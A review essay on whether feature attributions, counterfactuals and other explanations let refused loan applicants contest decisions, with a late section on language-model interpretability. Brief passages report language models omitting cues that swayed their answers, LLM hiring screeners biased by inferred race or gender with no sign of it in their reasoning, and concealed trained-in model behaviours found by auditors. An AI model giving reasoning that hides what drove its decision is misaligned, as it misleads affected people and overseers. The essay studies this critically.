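A refusal is wrong in fact if the applicant would have repaid, and wrong on the evidence if her true recorded features warranted approval. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error, which concern people whose features lie within a small distance ε of hers. A wrong decision nearby means that the model's decision would be wrong on the evidence for at least one such person. An inaccurate estimate nearby means that the model gets the probability of repayment wrong for at least one such person, even if the decision is right.

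If an applicant's records are accurate and her refusal is wrong on the evidence, there is a wrong decision nearby, because her own case counts as nearby. A wrong decision nearby requires an inaccurate estimate nearby. But an inaccurate estimate need not lead to a wrong decision, and a wrong decision nearby may be about someone else. Since most models are wrong about someone, an error nearby is weak evidence that her own refusal was wrong.

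### Explanations that contradict common sense

Some people hope that applicants will notice when an explanation makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found a case in a German credit dataset where a decision tree refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved one of 1,382 marks. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the tree must be wrong somewhere. It was also less accurate than approving everyone would have been. It judged 68% of the test cases correctly, in data where 70% of borrowers were good risks.

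They use an imaginary lender to show what does and does not follow from such a clash. The lender looks at a single feature, such as a savings score from 0 to 1. The true chance of repayment equals the score and the cut-off is 0.5, so everyone above 0.5 should get a loan. The lender's model estimates the chance as twice the score up to 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the score above that. It therefore approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else, including the safest borrowers. "Nearby" means within 0.1.

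One theorem on counterfactual explanations uses the rule that people with nearly identical features should get the same decision. If the rule holds for an applicant and her counterfactual, and the two are less than ε apart, the model must be wrong about one of them, because it decides their cases differently. It may not be wrong about her. Suppose an applicant with a score of 0.2 learns that the lender would have approved her at 0.26. If both scores are too low for a loan, the lender was right to refuse her and would be wrong to approve someone with a score of 0.26.

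The rule is also least reliable near a cut-off, where counterfactuals tend to fall. Any cut-off separates some people who are almost identical, and a search for the nearest approval looks for such pairs. Suppose two people each have debts of 10 and one missed payment. Under the loan formula used earlier, the one with an income of 49.9 scores 44.9, and the one with an income of 50 scores 45. The lender refuses the first and approves the second, and if its formula is right, both decisions are correct.

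For LIME, the rule of thumb concerns direction, for example that more savings should never lower the chance of repayment. Suppose LIME gives savings a negative coefficient w. The model then has an inaccurate estimate nearby, provided that all the altered copies z lie within ε of the applicant, that their features vary independently, and that LIME's line g fits the model p̂ well enough:

E[(g(z) − p̂(z))²] < Var(w × savings)

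If the true chance never falls as savings rise, it comes closest to a falling line by staying flat, so its average squared distance from the line is at least the variance on the right. A model closer to the line than this must differ from the truth somewhere nearby. Standard LIME includes distant copies in the fit, so the theorem covers only a version that leaves them out.

At a score of 0.6, LIME fits the imaginary lender's model perfectly with a slope of −2, even though the true chance of repayment rises with the score. The model estimates an 80% chance when the true chance is 60%. Both are above the cut-off, and the lender correctly approves everyone whose score is within 0.1 of this one. The same can happen with refusals. If a model's estimates fall from 30% to 10% over a range where the true chances rise from 10% to 30%, its slope is backwards but all its refusals are correct.

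The theorem on Anchors starts from a rule that certain facts are sufficient for a decision, such as "a score below 0.5 is enough to refuse". Suppose an anchor with precision 1 − δ points to the opposite decision. If more than a share δ of the nearby copies meet both the rule's conditions and the anchor's, at least one of those copies gets the wrong decision, because the anchor has too few exceptions to cover them all. For example, the imaginary lender approves someone with a score of 0.55, and the anchor is "between 0.25 and 0.75", with no exceptions. The lender therefore wrongly approves people with scores between 0.45 and 0.5, although the person at 0.55 does deserve approval.

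This counterexample works only because she doesn't meet the rule's conditions herself. If an applicant's true features are sufficient for a loan under a correct rule and the lender refuses her, the refusal is wrong on the evidence. To show this, she needs proof that the rule is correct, but she doesn't need an anchor. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small tree that refused all 83 training applicants who had a low checking-account status and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. Ten of them had savings that should have been enough for approval under a rule that the researchers assumed but did not test.

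All three theorems depend on the rule of thumb being right, but such rules have exceptions. A lender may properly approve an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old who is otherwise identical, and very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment. If the rule is wrong in her case, the clash proves nothing. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to have the same limits but have not proved this.

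### Correcting a false record

An applicant has a much stronger case if she can prove that her record is false. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is wrong on the evidence if the model is correct, the person can establish her true features, and the model decides differently when it uses them. In the loan example, removing the missed payment raises the applicant's score from 35 to 50, above the required 45. If she can prove that another customer missed the payment, the refusal is wrong on the evidence.

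The false record has to affect the decision. If the missed payment really was hers but her debts were 5, not 10, she would score 40 and the lender would still refuse her. She could insist on a correction, but she would not have shown that the refusal was wrong.

The proof assumes that the model is correct, but only at her corrected values. If the formula overrated people like her, her true record might not warrant approval, and the lender would have been right to refuse her only by luck. A lender would have difficulty raising this objection, because it would be disputing the formula it uses to refuse everyone else.

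### When equally good models disagree

An applicant with an accurate file can still ask whether another model would have approved her. Suppose the lender's team builds a hundred models from the same data by the same procedure, varying only choices such as settings and random seeds, and all of them meet the same accuracy requirement. Of these, 38 approve the applicant and 62 refuse her. If her features warrant approval, 62 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 38 are. At least 38 are therefore wrong in either case. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the probability of error:

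P(wrong on the evidence) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

With these hundred models, the estimated bound is 0.38.

The 0.38 bound concerns the probability of error across the modelling choices the team might have made. The lender has already made its choices, so the bound doesn't imply a 38% chance that her refusal was wrong. If her features warrant refusal, her own refusal is correct, and the errors all come from the 38 models that approve her, none of which the lender is using. The bound would also be 0.38 if 62 models approved her and 38 refused, although her complaint would then look considerably stronger. Putting a probability on this particular refusal requires an assumption that the theorem doesn't make, such as that the chance that approval is correct equals the share of models that approve.

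The argument assumes that the applicant's recorded features are accurate and that the lender's model is a random draw from the same process as the others. If the lender has a good reason to think its own model is better than the rest, the argument no longer applies. If all hundred models refuse her, the bound is zero, but they may all be making the same mistake.

The estimate is also rough. If the true share of approving models is 38%, a sample of a hundred models will usually contain between 29 and 47 that approve. The method also tends to underestimate the bound, because it always uses the share of the smaller group. When the models are evenly split, samples of a hundred give about 0.46 on average instead of 0.5.

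The choice of which models count as equally good matters more. The usual definition, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) follows, includes any model of a given type whose test error is within a set margin of a reference model's. Freiesleben and colleagues require that the models come from the same selection process, so that they all also reflect the builders' knowledge of the subject. This is a better reason to treat the models as equally well supported, but it makes the result depend partly on how the lender describes its process. For example, a lender might find three dissenting models if it counts only the random seed as open to change, but 38 if it also counts the model's settings.

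Their definition also holds the training data fixed. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that different training data can change decisions too, and that listing every equally good model is generally infeasible. But a small sample may be enough to estimate how much the models disagree. In experiments on employment data, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models gave reasonably good estimates if they covered all the important sources of variation, including the data. In one comparison, a small set came close to the result from about two million models.

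Disagreement between models is greatest for people near the cut-off, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work which found that it disproportionately affects minority groups. But the same split can arise in two ways. With a cut-off of 0.9, the models might all put an applicant between 0.88 and 0.92, so she is borderline but their estimates of her risk are similar. Or their estimates might range from 0.5 to 0.99, which means that the data contain little information about people like her. In that case, the lender would do better to find out more about her than to count how many models put her on each side of the cut-off.

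### Facts the model never considered

Even a perfect model with perfect records uses only the features its builders chose. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and people with an applicant's features repay 85% of the time. She has also signed a contract for a better-paid job, which the model has no input for. If people with her features and such a contract repay 95% of the time, the contract is overruling evidence. She can accept that the refusal was correct given the features the lender used and still argue that it is wrong given everything relevant.

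Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should form beliefs on all the available evidence, and they offer a theorem in support. The theorem is meant to show that, on average, an ideal model with more features never makes more decisions that are wrong in fact than an ideal model with fewer. As stated, this is true only when the cut-off is one half. For example, if 100 applicants each have a 0.72 chance of repaying and the cut-off is 0.7, the lender approves them all and 28 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 with a 0.60 chance and 50 with a 0.84 chance. The lender now refuses the weaker 50, 30 of whom would have repaid, and approves the others, 8 of whom default. The number of decisions that are wrong in fact rises from 28 to 38.

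The principle still holds if errors have different weights. A lender with a cut-off of 0.7 treats one default as about as bad as losing 2.3 good customers. On that scale, the total weight of its errors falls from about 65 to about 49. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims, as Freiesleben and colleagues want to show, but it doesn't always help applicants, since thirty people who would have repaid lost their loans because of it.

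Overruling evidence is harder to use than to define. The lender has probably never recorded job contracts, so it has no figure like the 95% above, and the applicant has to persuade someone that the contract matters enough. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet, as in Freiesleben and colleagues' example of a borrower with poor prospects who later wins the lottery and repays. Explanations of the model's output cannot supply the missing fact, though the applicant could at least see from a full list of the model's inputs what the lender had left out.

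### What an attribution reveals about the model

The theorems on rules of thumb assume that the applicant interprets her explanation correctly, but with feature attributions that is often impossible. If a model's only input is income, SHAP attributes the whole gap between her score and the average to income, say −19 points. She could get −19 from a model in which slightly more income would raise her score, or from one in which it would lower her score and scores rise steeply only at much higher incomes. She therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether a small pay rise would help.

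Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version. It covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between the output and the average output of the comparison group, and linear, meaning that when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP is one such method. The theorem has two further conditions:

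- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and the comparison group includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple joined-up straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, a user who sees only the attribution cannot reliably tell any two kinds of local behaviour apart. Suppose that, for every model in which more income helps, her test correctly indicates this at least 80% of the time. For some models in which more income hurts, the test will then wrongly indicate that it helps, also at least 80% of the time. She could do as well by guessing without the attribution. The proof works by changing the model far from the applicant until the attribution takes any desired value, while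 keeping the model's behaviour near the applicant the same.

The theorem doesn't cover the lender's original formula, because that formula is linear. If the applicant knows it is linear, she can work out an input's weight from its attribution, as long as her value for that input differs from the comparison group's average. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover yes-or-no entries, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values.

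Their remedy is to run the model repeatedly. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and we want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never give a false positive. For ten features changing together, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. Testing one suspicious entry in an applicant's file therefore takes few trials, but finding out how the model treats people like her in general takes many more.

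Later theorems have extended the result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can also fail on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. These rankings are for a whole model, so the result doesn't establish that the explanation of one person's refusal would change.

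Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove the broadest result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that the applicant could not have ruled out from her own decision alone. Whether an explanation is informative often depends on what she already knows about the type of model. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values, ordinary counterfactuals and anchors that allow exceptions are all uninformative, however many she receives. All three become informative if she knows that the tree has a limited depth. Two other kinds of explanation are informative even for trees of unlimited depth. An anchor without exceptions shows the decision for everyone it covers, and a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest one shows that the lender would refuse everyone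 closer to her than that counterfactual.

Günther and colleagues count only what a recipient can rule out with certainty and leave probable conclusions to future work. Their standard also concerns other people's decisions, which an applicant with a false record doesn't need to know about. She can learn from an ordinary counterfactual how the model would decide in one exact case, but almost nothing about the model as a whole. But if the counterfactual is "no missed payment" and she can prove that she never missed one, that exact case is her own, and the theorem on false records applies.

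### Explanations that have to jump

A lender can give opposite advice to two applicants with nearly identical files without having made an error. For example, a lender might offer small loans of up to 10 and large ones from 20, and refuse any amount in between. Someone who asks for 13 should be told to ask for less, and someone who asks for 17 should be told to ask for more. If the advice is a number that changes smoothly from negative (ask for less) to positive (ask for more), it must be zero for some amount between 13 and 17. An applicant who requests that amount gets no advice, although she could easily have changed her request.

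In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that, under certain assumptions, there is at least one continuous model for which no attribution method can both support recourse and be robust. An attribution supports recourse if it points towards a change that is within the person's reach and would improve the result enough, whenever such a change exists. It is robust if it changes continuously with the person's features. The theorem assumes that what people gain depends only on the model's output before and after the change, that some change in output would satisfy them but an unchanged output would not, and that they can move along a stretch of feature values longer than any single change within their reach. The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between a person's features and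 those of her counterfactual is itself an attribution.

Recourse and robustness are compatible for some models. Suppose people can change any feature and the approved cases form a convex region, meaning that anyone on a straight line between two approved people is also approved. Then there is always a single nearest approval, and it shifts smoothly as the applicant's features change. The original loan formula meets these conditions if its inputs can take any value. Fokkema and colleagues warn that the conflict can appear once a model includes a squared term, and they expect it in most decision trees and neural networks. They would give up robustness before recourse, or have lenders send applicants all the useful directions at once.

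### How often, and how strong a signal

These theorems prove that bad cases exist but don't measure how common they are. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by the model on which it does worst, and a lender may never use a model like that. They also prove one result about averages, for curves of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. For these curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. Lending models aren't drawn from that distribution, so the error rate for them may differ.

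Audit research shows the same gap between worst-case and average results. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that outsiders who see only decisions and explanations may need an impractically large number of them to check that a provider has not made the explanations up. *XAudit* (2022) examines audits that use explanations to test a model. Its worst-case results are also pessimistic, but in its experiments, every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries needed for an audit.

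The proofs also leave open whether a weak sign of error is enough to start a review. Under Huang and Grote's triggering standard, an applicant needs to show only a serious possibility of error, so it matters how much more often her kind of evidence appears when a refusal is wrong than when it is right. For the imaginary lender with the savings score, a counterfactual within 0.1 is useless as a sign of error. Refused applicants with such a counterfactual have scores either between 0.15 and 0.25, where refusal is right, or between 0.75 and 0.85, where it is wrong. If scores are evenly spread, half of these refusals are wrong, which is the same share as among all the lender's refusals.

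Another lender might issue 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong on the evidence. Suppose that 60% of the wrongly refused applicants can point to a clash between their explanation and a sound rule of thumb, and that 20% of the rightly refused can do the same. Of the 220 people with a clash, 30 were wrongly refused. That is roughly one in seven, compared with one in 20 among all refusals, which would be a reasonable basis for reviewing the 220 files but not for reversing all 220 decisions. If the clash were equally common in both groups, it would not help a reviewer find the wrong refusals. Finding out which lender is more typical requires data on real models and real refusals.

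## Computer experiments on whether explanations match the model

Experiments on real models can measure how often explanations fail, but researchers usually can't mark an explanation of a complex model right or wrong, because nobody has a list of the correct attributions. Instead, they use easier tests, which check whether two methods agree about the same person, whether one method gives the same answer when run twice, or whether a model still works when an explanation's simplified parts replace the model's real signals.

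### Two methods on the same case

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods to the same predictions. Two were LIME and Kernel SHAP, and the other four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. The data covered news sentences, photographs, 1,000 German loan applicants and 4,937 criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The researchers measured whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs, because data scientists had said in interviews that they look at these and don't compare the exact numbers across methods.

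For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the seven features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which has 20 features, and it was severe on text, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of a news sentence's 11 top-ranked words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP put about 85% of the top-ranked image regions in the same position, but two of the gradient methods produced pixel rankings with almost no correlation. The researchers ran the sampling-based methods until the results settled, or with far more samples than usual, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

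Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the lender's original formula, LIME gives income a slope of +1, because more income raises the score, while SHAP gives it −5, because the applicant earns less than average. Krishna and colleagues would count that as a disagreement about sign, though both numbers are correct. Similarly, among the gradient methods, two that report only the slope agreed closely with each other, as did two that also take the size of the input into account, but methods from different pairs disagreed. An applicant whose refusal letter just lists "income" can't tell which kind of explanation she has received.

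Explanation methods also disagreed about the most important features in a more recent study of lending. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined five models to predict default from 32,581 loan applications. Averaged over applicants, the SHAP and LIME rankings shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Pratama and Tseng ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, so the different samples may explain part of the gap. In this system, the choice of explanation method affected the ranking more than the choice of model did, since the five component models agreed much more closely and all had the same two features in their top three.

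*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across models that predict how goods travel. The full rankings correlated at between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because most features barely mattered in any of the models. But the average overlap between two models' top-five lists was only 0.44, roughly the figure for two lists that share three of their five features. The lower figure is the relevant one for a refused applicant, because applicants aren't sent full rankings.

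### Running the same method again

A lender can also get two different SHAP explanations from one model and one applicant. The software usually compares the applicant with a random sample of other people, and a new sample gives new attributions. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) redrew a sample of 100 people five times while holding the model and the person fixed. The top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs on one credit dataset, but in only about 3% to 4% on two other datasets.

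In one example, a neural network classified a German loan applicant as a bad risk with high confidence. The first run of the explanation method gave the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors. The second gave savings, checking account and credit history. If this applicant's credit history had mistakenly included someone else's default, only the second explanation would have pointed her towards the error.

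Better methods seem able to reduce this particular kind of instability, although Leonelli regards instability as a structural consequence of approximating a complex model with a simpler one, which better methods cannot cure. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the comparison sample grew from 100 people to 1,000. One of their own runs took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, a lender could repeat the calculation for everyone it refuses and report only the factors that keep appearing. It would have to be careful about shortcuts, because replacing the sample with a small set of typical people made the results steadier but could make them differ sharply from those computed with the full data.

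Stability is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored three explanation methods for robustness on a neural network trained on the Adult dataset. DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internals, scored 85, while LIME scored 18 and SHAP scored 14. Scores under 50 count as highly unstable. DeepLIFT's higher score is an advantage, but a method that ignored the model and gave everyone the same explanation would score perfectly.

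Retraining the model also changes explanations, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, and the credit limit ranked first in 96 of them, but features of middling importance changed places. In an experiment by Caraker and colleagues with 50 models trained on the same data, the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable. These rankings describe whole models rather than individual decisions, but they suggest that a complaint about the dominant factor is likely to still apply after the lender next updates its model, while one about the fifth or sixth factor may not.

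Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally caused more disagreement among explanations than rerunning SHAP did on small datasets, and less on large ones. Some of the instability also comes from the decisions themselves. When Pratama and Tseng changed their inputs very slightly, the estimated probability of default moved by nearly 8 percentage points on average. Faithful explanations of a model that sensitive should change from one applicant to the next.

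Even the way an engineer prepares the data can change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after grouping people's exact ages into bands. The share of the explanation that SHAP assigned to age changed 3 to 14 times as much as the share LIME assigned. But LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP between repeat runs with nothing changed. Part of SHAP's larger change may come from how it defines an attribution, so the experiment doesn't establish that SHAP is more sensitive than LIME.

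### An explanation chosen by the other side

This variety can help an engineer find faults in a model, since each method may reveal something the others missed. Bordt and colleagues argue that it becomes a serious problem when the two sides have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and, for some methods, the comparison data, and it can defend each choice as reasonable. Nothing about a complex model determines which attribution is correct, so an outsider who objects to the bank's choice has no standard to appeal to. The bank can therefore send whichever explanation is hardest to challenge and still say nothing false.

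Their experiments illustrate how much freedom the bank has in choosing an explanation. They explained one person's result from an income model with four algorithms and got four different explanations. SHAP put a lot of weight on the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals put the most on the ninth. A decision-maker's choice of model also determines which explanations are possible. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet had different SHAP explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. For a typical person in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. On a breast cancer dataset, changing a single measurement was often enough to flip the linear model's prediction but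 never flipped the random forest's, though both were similarly accurate.

These examples come from a few small datasets, and they don't show how often real lenders use the freedom they have. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations misleading.

Bordt and colleagues then consider bringing in an examiner. She would need to run the model to check whether the explanations relate to it at all. If she can run it, she would do better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by measuring refusal rates for different groups. With the source code and training data, she could also rule out a faulty implementation of SHAP, but she still could not prove that the bank should have used a different method or comparison group.

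The argument is convincing about attributions but weaker about counterfactuals, because an examiner who can run the model can test them. The bank can still choose which true counterfactual to give, which remains a problem, but the examiner can detect a false one. A regulator, rather than the bank, could also set the method, settings and comparison group for all lenders before any dispute arises. That choice would still be somewhat arbitrary, but lenders could not tailor it to a complaint. Bordt and colleagues accept that good default settings are possible in some cases and that researchers can exclude methods that don't respond to the model.

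Their advice to ignore explanations also suits an examiner who has access to the model. An applicant who has only a decision letter cannot test the model, so even a rough hint about which record to check may help her.

### Taking language models apart

Reconstruction-based explanations allow a more direct test, because researchers can put the reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse it performs. Gao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, using an autoencoder with 16 million parts. When they replaced GPT-4's internal signals with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The portion of the signals that no named part accounted for evidently contributed a good deal to GPT-4's predictions.

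In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related technique to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the technique captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A person affected by an AI decision needs an explanation of her own case, and the technique may well fail to provide one.

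Sparse autoencoders also gave disappointing results in practical tests. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team tried to detect harmful requests to a language model. Simple classifiers trained on the model's raw signals did better than classifiers trained on the autoencoder's parts, especially on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast with two staff of the interpretability company Goodfire, mentions the same weakness in detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, but gives no figures.

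In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by the Goodfire researcher Cammarata, argued that sparse autoencoders had been unnecessary. Researchers had turned to them because a network's neurons, the units that each output a single number, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata contends that people had mostly misread such examples. Counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons.

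Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on what counts as one job rather than two. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

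If the hypothesis is right, it removes one of the problems with reconstruction, because neurons are the model's own parts and an explanation built from them has no error left over from an imperfect copy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some support from work at Anthropic. They looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still be used for unrelated concepts in different contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. Its contribution is clear in either case, but a reader has to know the context to understand why the neuron makes it.

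*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model could use the descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. The replacement covered only the neuron's strong signals, and it repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

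The biggest obstacle for an affected person may be the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, 21.5% against 37.9%. But because it has far more neurons, it needed about 286,000 for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. A complete list of those neurons might be faithful, but no applicant could read it. Somebody would have to decide which neurons to mention, giving the decision-maker the same freedom to choose as with SHAP and LIME. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai had not yet finished a test of the 90% claim itself.

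On balance, the neuron results weaken the case for explaining models through reconstructions but improve the prospects for understanding language models by other means. The results come from tests of how models predict text and recall facts. A loan decision that depends on a long file and several steps of reasoning would be a harder test.

### Whether models mention what swayed them

To test a language model's stated reasons, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the cue, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

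In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models mention cues that change their answers. One cue was a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, and current systems may not have the same rates. The experiment still shows that detailed, sensible-looking reasoning can leave out what changed the answer.

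The evaluation group METR reported a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models could exploit a cue only by working through several steps, they almost always wrote about it. This makes sense, because a model that needs the written steps to reach its answer can hardly leave them out. But the influences that worry a rejected job applicant most are often simple ones, such as a name, which a model can act on without writing anything down.

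In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, screen job candidates. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, in favour of black and female candidates. Models could infer race or gender from hints like a college affiliation, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it. A rejected candidate who received that reasoning would have found no ground in it for a discrimination complaint, even though they might have had a good case.

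A lender can still give a wrong explanation if it computes attributions first and has a language model only put them into words. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with Phi-2, a small model from 2023, and checked one case closely. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, for a business venture, and the scoring model estimated a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan had by far the largest attribution, but the text never mentioned it. Instead, the text listed the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons for the high risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered the estimate.

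The researchers suspect that Phi-2 fell back on common assumptions about credit. That might explain the remark about the venture, but not the one about income, since few people assume that earning more makes someone a worse borrower. They stress that a single case doesn't give a failure rate. They recommend three automatic checks: that every factor in the text was among those supplied, that the text gives each factor's direction correctly, and that it includes the most important factor. These checks would have caught this letter. But they compare the text only with the SHAP attributions, so if those misrepresented the model, a letter that repeated them accurately would still pass.

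### Finding leaks and forbidden features

Explanation methods do well in some tests, particularly when somebody knows what to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that classified reviews of books and DVDs. The models were simple enough for the researchers to see which words each one used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than agreement between two methods, but it comes from models that people could understand without LIME.

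LIME also exposed a flaw in a model that distinguished posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanations showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The test could not detect this flaw because the training and test data shared the same quirk. A comparable flaw in lending might be a model's reliance on a code that staff add to a file only after a borrower falls behind. An engineer who saw that code at the top of a SHAP list would know at once that something was wrong.

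Looking inside a model can help in the same way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had trained into models and concealed. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they did better than keyword search and needed no labels. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions to avoid bias failed in realistic conditions. When they located the signals for race and gender inside open models and neutralised them, the differences in interview rates fell below 2.5%.

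A counterfactual can often show that a model uses a forbidden feature. If changing only the recorded race turns a refusal into an approval, the model used race. If the decision stays the same, race may still have influenced it through another feature. In Pratama and Tseng's SHAP ranking, an applicant's previous default came sixteenth out of 17 inputs. Previous defaults did matter, but mostly through the loan grade, an internal rating from A to G that already took them into account. A feature can therefore influence a decision but barely appear in an accurate explanation.

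In most of these successes, the person using the method had access to the model and wanted to find the fault. A refused applicant also wants to find it but has no access to the model, so she benefits only if someone at the bank looks for it and acts on what they find.

### A faithful account of a wrong decision

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and every explanation matched its model perfectly, an experiment by Bordt and colleagues suggests that the explanations would reveal little about the decisions. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same classifier again on random labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP attributes a model's output to its inputs whether or not the output makes sense.

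A faithful explanation matches what the model computed from the recorded facts, so it cannot show that those facts are false, as with the stranger's missed payment. It also would not have shown Pratama and Tseng that their model's estimated default probabilities were off by about 12 percentage points on average. They found this by comparing the estimates with what borrowers actually did.

The loan grade in their system could make a false record even harder to spot. If a stranger's default gets into an applicant's file, it worsens her grade, and the lender refuses her. SHAP correctly shows that the grade counted heavily against her and the default hardly at all. Pratama and Tseng note that a notice that leaves out previous defaults may be accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision. The applicant would be disputing a grade that the lender had calculated correctly from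 a false record.

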